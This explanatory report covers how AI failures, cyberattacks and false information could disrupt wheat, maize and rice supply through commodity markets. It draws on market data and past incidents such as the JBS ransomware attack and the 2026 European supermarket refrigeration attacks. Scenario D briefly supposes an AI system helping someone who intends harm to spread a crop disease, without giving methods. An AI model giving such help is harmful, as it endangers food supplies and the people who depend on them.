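# How AI-caused disruption of staple crops could spread through commodity markets

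## What are staple crop markets, and where are they fragile?

Staple crops, chiefly wheat, rice and maize, supply most human calories. Farms and food firms have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help grow, store and ship them. A failure of those AI systems, or an attack that targets or uses them, might set off a food crisis. This is a concern because modest shortfalls in these crops have sometimes led to large price spikes when governments blocked exports and buyers hoarded. AI did not cause those spikes, so much of the evidence is by analogy, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how grain markets work.

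### Who grows the grain and who sells it

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes monthly crop forecasts that grain traders around the world follow. Its June 2026 report, *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026), forecast a 2026/27 world harvest of 820 million tonnes of wheat, 1,300 million tonnes of maize and 538 million tonnes of milled rice. Animals eat about 63 percent of the maize and 20 percent of the wheat. In a bad maize year, livestock farmers can therefore absorb part of the shortage by switching feed or shrinking their herds. They can absorb much less of a rice shortage, because people eat most of the rice directly.

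Most of this grain stays in the country that grew it. On USDA's June figures, exports are 26 percent of world output for wheat, 16 percent for maize and 12 percent for rice. Economists call a market thin when so little of the crop is traded internationally. Exports are roughly what a country has left after feeding itself, so a small drop in a large producer's harvest can cut world trade sharply. India, for instance, grows about 150 million tonnes of rice and exports 25 million. A 5 percent shortfall in its crop would equal 1.4 percent of world output but 12 percent of world trade. India also has about 50 million tonnes of rice in storage, more than enough to cover that shortfall, so the effect on foreign buyers would depend largely on what the Indian government chose to do.

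Few countries export staple crops on a large scale. Russia, the European Union, Canada, Australia, the United States, Argentina and Ukraine ship 84 percent of the world's wheat exports. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine ship 89 percent of maize exports, and the United States alone ships 39 percent. India, Vietnam, Thailand and Pakistan ship 72 percent of rice exports, and India alone ships 40 percent.

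The largest growers of staple crops are often not the largest exporters. The production shares here come from *Market Monitor* (2026), published by the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), a joint monitoring service of ten international bodies. China grows 17 percent of the world's wheat, 23 percent of its maize and 26 percent of its rice, and keeps nearly all of it. Russia grows 11 percent of the world's wheat, but USDA's June forecast put its share of wheat exports at 22 percent.

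Some countries have no real alternative to imports. Bangladesh imports almost 90% of its wheat, and North Africa imports about 60%. Japan imports nearly all its maize. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam grow almost no wheat and together import more than 31 million tonnes of it a year.

### Why lost grain stays lost until the next harvest

A wheat or maize field in the temperate zones usually produces one crop a year. Northern farmers sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer. American farmers plant maize in spring and harvest it in autumn. The southern hemisphere's seasons are about half a year apart from the north's. At the start of December 2026, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported that northern farmers were sowing winter wheat while southern farmers were sowing maize.

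The damage from a disruption therefore depends heavily on when it happens. A farmer who loses a week at planting can often still sow or switch to another crop. According to AMIS, the plants are generally most sensitive from late leaf growth through flowering and grain formation. A loss at that stage leaves no time to start again. At harvest, ripe grain can spoil if it is left in the field.

High prices persuade farmers to plant more, but the extra grain arrives months later. Until then, a country can only draw down its stocks, import, or consume less. Harvests elsewhere shorten the wait, more so for some crops than for others. Argentina and Australia, which harvest wheat around the turn of the year, supply about 17 percent of wheat exports, while Brazil and Argentina supply 40 percent of maize exports. Rice growers in Bangladesh and Vietnam harvest three crops a year. These later harvests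 ease temporary shortages, but because buyers were already counting on them, they replace lost grain only to the extent that farmers sow more than they had planned.

### What futures markets do

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of grain on a set future date at a price agreed now. A farmer who sells December maize in May knows in advance what the crop will earn, and a feed mill that buys the contract knows what it will pay. Investment funds that never handle grain trade the same contracts to profit from price changes, and most traders close their positions before delivery is due. Trading in maize futures on the Chicago exchange averaged 76 million tonnes a day in August 2026, by AMIS's count, which is more than a third of the maize that all countries export in a year.

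Grain merchants use futures prices as a reference when pricing actual cargoes, so expectations about a crop can change what buyers pay well before harvest. Chicago maize prices rose to a three-year high that August, partly because of trouble with Black Sea exports and partly because USDA and a tour of American fields both found lower yields than traders had expected. Most of the feared loss did not happen. In October USDA raised its estimate of the US crop to 16 billion bushels, almost exactly its June forecast, and by November maize prices were falling sharply as the harvest came in.

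Rice has no futures market comparable to those for wheat, maize and soybeans. Rice futures trade so lightly that AMIS does not calculate a volatility measure for them, although it does for the other three crops. Rice importers therefore have less public information about where others think the price is going.

### How prices and governments respond to scarcity

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity of demand for wheat were −0.1, a 10 percent rise in price would cut consumption by 1 percent. For staples, the elasticities of supply and demand are both close to zero, because people keep eating when prices rise and farmers cannot add to a harvest that is already in. A small shortage may therefore require a large price rise to reduce consumption to match supply.

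Governments rarely leave that adjustment to the market. An export restriction is a ban, quota, tax or minimum price that a government uses to limit food sales abroad. India banned wheat exports in 2022, allowed limited exports from January 2026 and, according to AMIS, lifted the restrictions on 24 August. In the 2025/26 season, it grew 118 million tonnes of wheat and, by USDA's estimate, exported 0.25 million tonnes.

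Export restrictions are one form of price insulation, which means changing trade barriers to keep domestic prices from following world prices. An importing country does this when it cuts its rice tariff as the world price rises and restores the tariff when the price falls. This helps its own shoppers, but because they keep buying as before, people in other countries have to cut back more.

Price transmission is the share of a change in the world price that reaches domestic prices. If the world wheat price rises by 50 percent and the domestic price rises by 10 percent, transmission is 20 percent. World and domestic price changes can differ widely. The World Bank's *Food prices climb as conflicts and El Niño tighten grain supplies*, from November 2026, reported that its index of world food prices was 15 percent higher in October than a year earlier, while median food inflation in developing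 and emerging economies was 3.9 percent in the third quarter. The comparison is rough, because shop prices also reflect processing and transport costs, and food inflation includes foods that are rarely traded internationally. Some countries were also far from the median, such as Iran, where food inflation reached 122 percent.

### How much grain is in store, and who holds it

Stocks are the only source of extra grain between harvests. They are usually measured by the stocks-to-use ratio, which is the grain in storage at the end of a season as a percentage of a year's consumption. A country that consumes 100 million tonnes a year and ends the season with 25 million has a ratio of 25 percent, or three months' supply. For 2026-27, the World Bank projected world ratios of 21.5 percent for maize, 34 percent for wheat and 37.2 percent for rice. The maize figure is the lowest since 2012-13, though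 well above the 13.2 percent of 2010-11.

Stocks amount to eleven weeks' supply of maize and more than four months' supply of wheat and rice, but much of this grain is in China, which exports very little of what it stores.

| Crop | World stocks-to-use ratio | China's share of world stocks | Stocks-to-use ratio outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 21.5% | 59% | 11.5% |
| Wheat | 34% | 44% | 23% |
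| Rice | 37.2% | 56% | 21% |

The world ratios in the table are the World Bank's. The other two columns are calculated from country figures that USDA published in June for the same season. By October, USDA's totals for world stocks had changed by no more than 3 percent. In June it expected China to end the season with 121 million tonnes of wheat, 166 million of maize and 108 million of rice in stock, but to export 1 million tonnes of wheat, practically no maize and 2.2 million tonnes of rice.

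China's reserves help other importers indirectly, because they allow China to get through a poor harvest without outbidding them. Panic buying by a country of that size would itself be a shock. But the reserves will not supply importers such as Egypt or Bangladesh, for whom exporters' stocks are more relevant. The seven main wheat exporters were due to end the season with about 60 million tonnes between them, less than four months of world imports.

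The usable buffer for rice is even smaller. India holds 50 million of the 85 million tonnes stored outside China, and it has more influence over world exports than any other country. Excluding both countries, the ratio for the rest of the world drops to about 13 percent.

Grain can also be physically stuck, which raises stocks. In its November 2026 *Food Outlook*, FAO forecast that world cereal stocks would rise by 1.8 percent, largely because wheat was piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where attacks and blocked ports were holding back shipments. *Global Wheat Stocks Head for a Record*, a farm-news article by Keith Good (2026), relays AMIS's December forecast that wheat stocks would be the largest ever in a season when wheat trade shrinks.

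All of these numbers are estimates, and the agencies that make them disagree widely. In early September AMIS published two forecasts of world wheat stocks, 350 million tonnes from FAO and 275 million from USDA. The difference is more than a third of annual wheat trade, and about half of it comes from the agencies' different estimates of China's stocks. By FAO's figures, China holds between 45 and 50 percent of the stocks of each of the three grains, and the maize ratio for the rest of the world is 16 percent. That is higher than USDA's 11.5 percent, but still below the global ratio usually quoted in headlines.

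### From a fault to hunger

A fault in an AI system would cause hunger only through a chain of five links, and the chain could break at any of them. AI matters most at the start. Once prices are rising, importers and governments react to real or apparent scarcity much as they would during a drought. Past droughts, wars and export bans are therefore a better guide to the later links than to the earlier ones.

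1. **Fault.** A system that farms or food firms depend on fails, or an attacker disables or misuses it. One farm's trouble is invisible on the world market. The case that matters is correlated failure, in which many farms or firms fail at once because they rely on the same system, and it matters most at a bad moment in the crop calendar.

2. **Lost grain, or fear of loss.** The fault causes a supply shock, a sudden and unexpected fall in the amount of a crop produced or available. Alternatively, traders come to believe that it will.

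3. **Price rise.** How far prices climb depends on the size of the shortfall, on the elasticities of supply and demand, and on how much stored grain buyers can actually reach.

4. **Trade restrictions and hoarding.** Exporting governments hold grain back and importers buy more than they need, which raises prices again and gives others a reason to do the same. Such a chain of responses is a cascade. Its strength varies a good deal: according to FAO's *State of Agricultural Commodity Markets explores how best to cope with shocks*, from July 2026, export restrictions affected 16 percent of the calories in world trade in 2007-08 but only 8 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic.

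5. **Hunger.** Higher prices reach households that already spend much of their income on food, or the food does not reach them at all. This can take a long time. The World Bank's *Food Security Update* (2026) notes that when El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, upsets the rains, the worst hunger typically comes in the following lean season, the months before a new harvest when families have used up their own stores. If grain lost to an AI fault followed the same course, the worst hunger could come many months after engineers had repaired the system.

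## Where does staple farming depend on AI, and how could it fail?

Whether a fault could start this chain depends on how much staple farming relies on AI, which varies widely from place to place. On American grain farms, AI comes mostly with large machines and their software. In India, it reaches small farmers as text messages about rain. Some of the technology that farmers would miss most, such as satellite steering, is not strictly AI, but AI features often run on the same tractors, data links and supplier accounts, so one fault could stop both.

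### Machines that steer, plant and spray

Auto-steer uses satellite positioning to keep a tractor or combine harvester on a set line while the driver stays in the cab. USDA's *Most row crop acreage is now managed using auto-steer and guidance systems* gives the share of planted area managed with auto-steer for each main US crop. For the same crops and years, USDA also found that adoption was highest among the largest fifth of farms.

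| US crop | Survey year | Planted area under auto-steer | Adoption among the largest fifth of farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 2016 | 58.4% | 73% |
| Winter wheat | 2017 | 55.9% | 82% |
| Soybeans | 2018 | 54.5% | 68% |

By 2023, 70 percent of large crop farms and 52 percent of midsize farms used automatic steering systems, according to USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*.

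USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) seems to contradict these figures, but it measures the share of farms, and acreage is a better measure for the grain supply. It found that only 22 percent of US farms used any precision agriculture, a term that covers satellite guidance, yield maps, drones and even robotic milking. USDA treats any place that sells $1,000 of produce a year as a farm, so a retired couple with a few cattle counts as much as a 5,000-acre maize grower. The share was 42 percent in Iowa and Illinois, which grow a great deal of maize, and 50 percent in North Dakota, a wheat state. All these shares had fallen since 2023, when the national figure was 27 percent and Iowa's was 54 percent.

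AI plays a larger part in deciding what the machine should apply. A prescription is a digital map that sets how much seed, fertiliser or pesticide each part of a field should get, and software can draw one up from satellite images, soil tests and past yields. The planter or sprayer then varies its rate as it moves. Fewer farmers use these tools. USDA found that yield maps, soil maps and variable-rate equipment were each used on only 5 to 25 percent of US winter wheat and rice acreage, though maize and soybean growers have used them more widely for years.

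Most of this equipment assists the farmer. If auto-steer fails, the driver takes the wheel, with some overlaps and gaps between rows. If a prescription fails to load, the farmer can plant the whole field at one rate, as most did a generation ago. But if a driverless machine fails, the farm may no longer employ anyone to take over. Farmers told USDA that saving labour and reducing fatigue were among their main reasons for buying precision equipment. A farm that has used the saved labour to manage more land with fewer people has fewer workers to fall back on when the equipment stops.

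### Chatbots and pest apps

Farmers have taken up general-purpose chatbots quickly. *Farmers Explore AI but Trust Takes Time* (Martin, 2026) describes a survey by the communications firm MorganMyers in which 75 percent of farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, nearly half of them at least weekly. They preferred these tools to ones made for agriculture. Row-crop growers, who include maize and soybean farmers, were slower to start than dairy farmers. *AI Use Grows Among Farmers, but Trust Remains Low* (Burnette, 2026) reports that a much smaller share of North American farmers, 23 percent, use generative AI for farm tasks. The two figures measure different things, and the lower one is a better indicator of dependence because it covers farm tasks specifically.

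Claims Journal's *Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says* (2026) nonetheless describes a surge in farmers' use of AI, mainly for planning and managing the farm. Their trust in AI has not kept up with their use of it. *Farmers Adopt AI While Still Trusting Agronomists Most* (St. James, 2026) reports that 6 percent of surveyed farmers named AI as a trusted source for decisions, while 56 percent named technical agronomists, the crop specialists who advise farms.

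In India, AI reaches farmers mainly through the state. The government's National Pest Surveillance System uses machine learning to identify pests from photographs that farmers upload. Voice&Data's *AI adoption accelerates in agriculture with new govt measures* reports that the system covers 66 crops and more than 432 pests, and that it is used by over 10,000 extension workers, the public advisers who visit farms. These workers could therefore pass on a wrong answer from the system to farmers who have never opened the app.

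### India's monsoon forecasts

The largest known use of AI in staple farming is forecasting the monsoon in India, where many farmers sow when it arrives. Seedlings can die if farmers sow on a first burst of rain and a dry spell follows, but farmers who wait too long lose part of the season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the monsoon's local start to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*.

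*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the forecasts. They first used 124 years of rain-gauge records to estimate how likely the monsoon is to begin on each date in each place. As the season goes on without rain, their statistical model drops the dates that have passed and raises the odds for those that remain. In one region where the monsoon had not begun by 26 June, the historical record alone gave a 9 percent chance that it would start in the next week, and the updated model gave 42 percent. The team then added rainfall forecasts from two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and gave each source more weight at the time ranges where it had proved reliable. Farmers received probabilities for each of the coming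 weeks and decided for themselves when to sow.

The statistical half was essential because, more than a week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably beat what a farmer could work out from the calendar and the sky. They therefore failed the team's test for sending a forecast out. The blend was useful up to four weeks ahead. It also captured the pause in the unusual 2025 monsoon, which reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. But in seven of the 28 grid squares that the programme served, each about 200 kilometres across, the rains had begun before the first text went out.

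In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31 and 52 percent of farmers said they had changed their land preparation, sowing dates or other planting decisions in response to the forecasts. A trial by Burlig and colleagues, reviewed by the Innovation Commission (2025), found that farmers cultivated more land and spent 34 percent more before harvest when the forecast was for a longer season than they had expected. But the same review cites a programme in Maharashtra in which texts about weather and markets changed nothing.

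In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own monsoon forecast, which combines AI with conventional weather models. Outlook Business reported that the department issues it every Wednesday and predicts when the monsoon will reach each block, a subdivision of a district, up to four weeks ahead, with an error of about four days. Farmers managed without such forecasts until 2025 and could do so again if the service stopped, but a wrong forecast could do more harm than an outage.

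### Breeding and grain handling

Breeders use AI to search seed collections, measure plants from photographs and predict which genes will produce a useful trait. A new variety can take a decade or more to develop, and CSIS's *AI and Global Food Security*, a series of round-table reports from a Washington think tank, forecasts that AI will shorten that considerably. A breeding mistake is unlikely to cause a sudden shortage, because breeders still test new varieties in the field and a poor one spreads only as fast as farmers buy its seed. If it does badly, farmers can go back to an older variety the next year.

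Grain handling can fail much faster. After harvest, trucks take the crop to silos and elevators, the tall storage buildings where operators weigh, grade, dry and ventilate it before sending it on by road, rail or ship. AI helps with grading, spotting contamination and predicting demand, but people can also do this work, though more slowly. Dryers and fans are harder to do without because damp grain spoils within days or weeks. Most run on ordinary industrial controls rather than AI, but many now connect to the internet. An elevator also serves many farms, so a failure there affects more grain than a failure on a single farm.

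### Warnings about shared systems

Asaf Tzachor of the University of Cambridge and four colleagues published a broad analysis of the risks of using AI in farming in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2022. According to AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022), their main warning was that people have a poor understanding of how AI could affect farms, farmers and food security. The paper sorts the risks by the stage at which they arise.

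Some AI failures begin with data. Research has long favoured wheat, rice and maize over crops such as cassava and sorghum, so AI tools may serve the poorest growers badly. For wheat, rice and maize, this bias is more of an advantage than a danger. Other failures come from how the tools are designed, and their harms build up over years. A model that maximises this year's yield may recommend too much fertiliser and slowly damage the soil, and small farmers may miss out on the benefits altogether.

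The risk of a sudden loss comes from deploying AI at scale. Tzachor and colleagues argued that commercial farms would come to rely on a few common machine-learning platforms, making those platforms central points of failure. They imagined a huge area planted with a single crop variety, where the same algorithms controlled irrigation, fertilizing and inspection. One model error or badly calibrated sensor could then cause widespread crop failure. They also warned that automated systems might react to one another faster than people could intervene, as trading programs have done in financial flash crashes. Their proposed remedies included trials in supervised test environments and having ethical hackers look for weaknesses.

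The paper describes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are. The real cases it cites were ransomware attacks on food companies, not AI failures. Its examples of shared platforms, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are less convincing than its general point, because they are software toolkits for building models, and a fault in one would not stop every tractor at once. A single fault could reach many farms more directly through cloud services, satellite correction signals or manufacturers' updates.

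Later work has supplied better examples of shared parts. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six AI weather models on the Indian monsoon. Most share a historical training dataset, ERA5, whose rainfall figures have known flaws. The models also generally overstated the probability of the events they forecast. A ministry that switched from one model to another might therefore still get the same errors. But the models differed in performance and none was best everywhere, so the team recommended blending them.

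Daigle and Odd argue in *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI makes intrusions faster and cheaper, which turns small, scattered farms into worthwhile targets. They are writing about Canada and want its government to map the digital services its food system depends on.

Two findings conflict with the 2022 paper. The paper predicted that poor internet access would shut small farmers out of AI, yet India reached 38 million farmers with ordinary text messages. This lets more farmers benefit, but also exposes more of them to the same mistake. CSIS's July 2026 round table on food systems concluded that effective AI tools are often so local that they are hard to use elsewhere. If that remains true, large areas will rarely be farmed using identical algorithms.

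### How correlated failure works

If 10,000 farms each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious software failure in a season, about 100 will have one in a typical season, and more than 150 almost never will. If all 10,000 rely on one system with the same 1 percent chance of failing, the average is still 100 farms a season, but all 10,000 fail together in about one season out of 100. A long run of good seasons is therefore weak evidence that a shared system is safe.

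Such a failure would build up in stages:

1. Many farms come to rely on the same part, perhaps without knowing it. Two brands of tractor may use the same positioning signal, and two advice apps may send their questions to the same language model.
2. Something changes in that part. A supplier sends out a faulty update, a data centre goes down, or a retrained model starts to misjudge one kind of soil.
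3. The effects point the same way. When farmers make their own mistakes, some sow too early and others too late, and the errors partly cancel. A shared error moves them all in one direction.
4. The fault lasts too long for the season. Farmers can make up a lost day by working later. They may not be able to make up two weeks in the middle of planting.
5. The workarounds run short. Everyone needs the same mechanics, hired drivers or replacement seed in the same week.

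The size of the loss is roughly the product of three shares: the share of the crop that relies on the system, the share of that area where farmers find no workaround in time, and the share of the yield lost there. In a hypothetical country where the system covers 40 percent of the crop, a quarter of that area has no workaround, and yields there fall by a fifth, the loss is 2 percent of the harvest. A fault that affects a large share of farms may therefore reduce the harvest only slightly, and a good fallback can matter as much as a reliable system.

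### Five scenarios

**Scenario A: a shared platform fails at planting or harvest.** A service that many machines use stops by accident, through a bad update or a lost signal. To cause serious losses, the outage must affect much of a region, last for a large part of the sowing or harvest period, and disable something the machines need to work. Farmers would notice at once, because the screen would go blank or auto-steer would disengage. If only auto-steer or prescriptions failed, they could drive by hand, plant at a single rate and use maps saved on the tractor. If the engine would not start, or the machine had no cab, they would need older or borrowed equipment and would have to compete with their neighbours for it.

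**Scenario B: a shared model gives wrong advice or forecasts over a wide area.** The system keeps running, but for this failure to do widespread damage, the model must be wrong in the same direction for many farms, farmers must believe it, and no other adviser must correct it in time. India's monsoon forecast is the clearest case. Masiwal and colleagues warn that a forecast that leads farmers to plant much too early, which they call a false alarm, risks crop failure because seeds sprout long before there is enough rain. If the survey responses from Madhya Pradesh and Bihar held for everyone who got a text, between 12 and 20 million farmers would have changed their plans. Many of those changes would be small, and farmers who also checked the sky themselves would avoid some of the damage.

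Farmers might notice nothing for weeks, until seedlings wilted or a pest that the app had classed as harmless spread through the field. They could fall back on their own experience, a local agronomist or a second forecast, and after that they could sow again if they had the seed, the money and enough of the season left. Large forecast errors already happen without AI being to blame. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that India's weather service forecast that the 2026 monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. About half of India's cultivated land has no irrigation, and the article argues that for farmers there, an error like that can decide whether they have a crop or have to pay to reseed. However, Aitken and colleagues found that the Kerala date is a poor guide to when the rains start elsewhere, so a farmer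 in central India had little reason to act on it.

**Scenario C: an attacker disables farm or grain-handling systems.** The attacker may target AI systems or use AI to attack ordinary ones. To have a large effect, the attacker must reach either a supplier that serves many sites or many sites separately, and the damage must outlast the time it takes to restore them. Quiet changes to settings would be harder to notice than locked screens. Daigle and Odd mention a Canadian silo where someone remotely altered the temperature and humidity controls in 2025. Operators can run many dryers by hand, weigh trucks with paper tickets and send grain to another elevator, but at the height of harvest, spare capacity is scarce and wet grain must be dried quickly. Unlike an accident, an attack can be timed for the worst week.

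**Scenario D: AI helps someone spread a crop disease.** An AI system would have to give someone who intends harm help they could not easily find elsewhere. The disease would then have to take hold, which depends on the weather and on whether local varieties resist it, and spread before anyone contained it. Farmers would have little reason to suspect a deliberate act, because pests and diseases already destroy up to 40 percent of harvests a year, according to CSIS. Returning to manual control would not stop the disease, so the defences are the usual ones: inspecting fields, treating or destroying infected crops, restricting the movement of plants and soil, and sowing resistant varieties the next season. AI systems such as India's pest surveillance could also help by detecting an outbreak earlier.

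**Scenario E: false information about supply spreads, but no crop is lost.** AI-generated reports, images or faulty estimates lead traders or governments to believe that grain is scarce. Their fear starts the chain of disruption, even though farms are operating normally.

### Why failures may stay small

There are good reasons to think scenarios A to C would reduce grain harvests only slightly. Many growers do not use the technology, and most of those who do can work without it. Farms differ in soil, crops, machines and suppliers, so even a fault in a popular system would leave many of them unaffected. MorganMyers also found that farmers weigh AI recommendations against years of experience, and the 6 percent who named AI as a trusted source are too few to spread a bad recommendation across a region. India's forecasters added some protection by blending several sources and sending probabilities,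 which let a cautious farmer choose to wait.

Low adoption also limits the danger where a lost harvest would hurt most. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Supply Chain Risk Management* (Tzachor, 2020) surveyed 72 agricultural researchers about staple supply chains in North America and in large producers such as India, China and Brazil. They expected AI to be hardest to introduce in the most vulnerable parts of developing countries' supply chains. Tzachor presented this as bad news because AI could help there, but it also means that those parts depend less on AI.

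This reassurance is weaker for some farms than for others. The largest American grain farms use the most automation, and the United States is the largest maize exporter, so a low national average hides high dependence among the farms that grow maize for export. Trusting agronomists protects farmers only if the agronomists do not consult the same model. Separate local tools can also rely on the same outside supplier, just as the weather models share training data. Adoption can also rise quickly. India went from having no such forecast to 38 million recipients in a single season.

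Most of these arguments don't apply to Scenario D, because a plant disease can infect the fields of farmers who have never used AI. Farmers could slow it by planting different crop varieties, but not by using different software. In the other physical scenarios, farmers almost anywhere could manage a brief failure by falling back on manual methods. The plausible causes of a large loss in those scenarios are a long outage among big exporters at planting or harvest, or a confident but wrong forecast that millions of rain-fed farmers follow before anyone can correct it.

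## What have outages and cyberattacks on farming and food done so far?

No outage or cyberattack is known to have caused a large loss of grain. The best-documented incidents stopped slaughterhouses, dairies, shop freezers, factories and, for a weekend, the automatic steering on tractors. Investigators have not traced any of them to a failed AI system, so they are useful only as analogies, showing how farms and food firms cope when they lose digital systems.

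| Incident | What stopped | For how long | Known effect on supply or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, May–June 2021 | Meat plants in the US, Canada and Australia | About three days | 22% fewer US cattle slaughtered on the worst day; beef prices up by a few percent |
| NEW Cooperative, September 2021 | Computers for handling grain and animal feed | No firm public figure | No known loss of grain |
| Solar storm, May 2024 | Precise satellite steering | About two days | Slight delay to US maize planting |
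| Fairlife, July 2026 | Four US dairy plants | About 10 days | Little effect in shops |
| European refrigeration, October and November 2026 | Fridges and freezers in hundreds of supermarkets | Hours to days | Spoiled food, but no national shortage |
| AGCO's PTx business, November 2026 | Some factories | More than three weeks | Unfilled equipment orders |

### JBS and the price of beef

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. On 30 May 2021, JBS, the world's largest meat processor, discovered a ransomware attack and shut plants that produce nearly a quarter of US beef, according to D'Agostino (2022). USDA estimated that American meatpackers slaughtered 22 percent fewer cattle on 1 June than a week earlier. JBS paid a ransom of $11 million. By 3 June it said all its plants were running again and it had lost less than one day's production.

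One day's output from a quarter of the industry is about 0.1 percent of a year's beef. Most of that output was only delayed, since the cattle could go to slaughter later.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, nonetheless attributes a 25 percent rise in meat prices to the attack. Price data do not support a figure that large. In the official US consumer price index, beef rose 4.5 percent between May and June 2021, and meat, poultry, fish and eggs together rose 2.5 percent. Even if the attack caused the entire increase in beef prices, that would be less than a fifth of the GAO's figure.

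Wholesale prices, which USDA publishes daily, also suggest that the attack had a small effect. They rose by a few percent that week, but they had already climbed by more than a third since mid-March, as restaurants reopened and packers ran short of workers. By mid-July they were lower than just before the attack. Retail beef prices in the US were about 20 percent higher in October 2021 than a year earlier, so the GAO's figure is closer to a year of beef inflation than to the effect of a three-day stoppage.

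### Grain cooperatives at harvest

The attack on NEW Cooperative, a farmer-owned business in Iowa that buys and stores grain and supplies animal feed, came closer to staple crops. Ransomware struck it in September 2021, as Midwestern farmers began harvesting maize and soybeans, and the attackers demanded $5.9 million. Its network also managed the feeding schedules of millions of chickens, pigs and cows, as D’Agostino notes, so a long outage would have endangered animals sooner than grain.

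The cooperative took its systems offline, and its staff found other ways to receive grain and send out feed. Its negotiator told the attackers, in messages that later leaked, that about 40 percent of US grain production ran on the cooperative's software. The negotiator had reason to exaggerate to get the cooperative's files back, and American farmers' record maize yield that year does not suggest that so much production depended on the software.

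The FBI counted ransomware attacks on six grain cooperatives during that harvest. In April 2022 it warned that criminals were timing attacks for planting and harvest, when victims are more willing to pay. But those six cooperatives handled only a small part of a harvest that passes through thousands of elevators.

### The solar storm of May 2024

A solar storm, not an attack or a software fault, caused the closest thing so far to a shared farming system failing at planting time. Between 10 and 12 May 2024, the strongest such storm in two decades disturbed the upper atmosphere, which satellite signals cross to reach tractors. Precise steering depends on a fixed station at a known location, which measures the error in the satellite signal so that nearby tractors can subtract it from their own readings. During the storm, the error changed so quickly from place to place that this correction stopped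 working properly.

Many farmers in the American Midwest were planting maize that weekend. Some stopped and waited, while others steered by hand. A John Deere dealer warned customers that rows planted during the storm might not be where their machines had recorded them, which could cause trouble when they sprayed or fertilised later in the season.

The effect on the crop was too small to see in national figures. By USDA's weekly count, farmers had planted 49 percent of the maize area by 12 May, compared with a five-year average of 54 percent, and rain caused part of that lag. A week later they had planted 70 percent, compared with an average of 71. The national maize yield that year was another record.

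This is good evidence that American grain farming can cope without precise steering for two days, but much weaker evidence that it could do so for two weeks. The storm also left engines, planters and farm software working, whereas a bad update or an attack might not.

### Milk and freezers in 2026

Coca-Cola disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into systems at Fairlife, its American brand of filtered milk and protein shakes. Fairlife stopped production at all four of its US plants. Most production was running again 10 days after the attack (Eastlake, 2026, *Coca-Cola’s Fairlife resumes operations after attack*). The stoppage barely affected shops because Fairlife had enough finished stock to keep supplying them (Wenk, 2026, *Coca-Cola resumes ‘majority’ of Fairlife U.S. production after cyberattack*). Stored grain would similarly protect against a short stoppage at a mill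 or port, if buyers could reach it.

The attacks on European supermarkets that autumn were more unusual, because the attackers destroyed food and made no demands. On 12 October they changed the settings on refrigeration systems across France, raising some to 50°C. The finance minister told parliament that the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets but posed no risk to national food supplies (AsiaOne, *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*, 2026). *The Cost of Losing Your Cool* (Warring, Kraatz-Dunkel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 350. The higher figure has better support, since the Paris prosecutor's office also counted around 700 victims. But not all of those stores lost food. The chain Coopérative U said that 80 of its 2,000 stores were affected and that most of them kept their fridges working.

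Three weeks later, on 2 November, another cyberattack hit supermarket refrigeration, this time in nine countries from Portugal to Estonia, according to Coker's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026). CircleID's *Cyberattacks on Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Spread Across Europe* put the total at more than 100 stores. Only a small share of each chain's stores was affected: Carrefour reported problems in about 15 of its 700 Belgian stores, and the Swedish chain Coop in six of around 800, according to AFP's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026).

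The attacks are a real case of correlated failure. Rival supermarket chains in different countries had trouble at the same time because they used refrigeration controls from the same two manufacturers, Danfoss of Denmark and Copeland of the United States. Much of the equipment was old and no longer received security updates. Staple crops were barely affected, since shops do not refrigerate flour, rice or pasta.

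Repairs also took time to reach every customer. The Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel told AFP that it began securing its customers' systems after the October attack, but about 10 percent were still unprotected when the second wave came. Martin (2026) reported in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* that the affected units needed physical changes as well as new software, which means sending a technician to each one. A grain company with old controllers on hundreds of dryers could face the same problem in the middle of a harvest.

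### The intrusion at AGCO

The most recent incident involves AGCO, an American tractor maker that supplies farms directly. Its PTx business sells equipment for automatic steering, precise planting and driverless operation. Farmers can fit this equipment to tractors of other brands, so a problem at PTx could spread well beyond AGCO's own customers.

Monitum OT's *AGCO reports cyberattack that has shut down its PTx farming system* (2026) relays a news report that a cyberattack had kept AGCO's "smart farming and autonomous system" shut down since November.

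AGCO described a narrower disruption in a filing to US regulators on 7 December, quoted in *AGCO, metro Atlanta based agriculture giant, reports cybersecurity attack* (Wenk, 2026). The company said it detected an intruder in "certain business and manufacturing systems" at PTx on 15 November. Three weeks later, some PTx facilities were still out of action and the company could not fill some orders. It had found no evidence that the attack affected the quality or safety of products already in use, or that the intruder had reached the rest of AGCO. On this account, farmers could keep using PTx steering already installed on their tractors, but those who had ordered new planter kits might have to wait.

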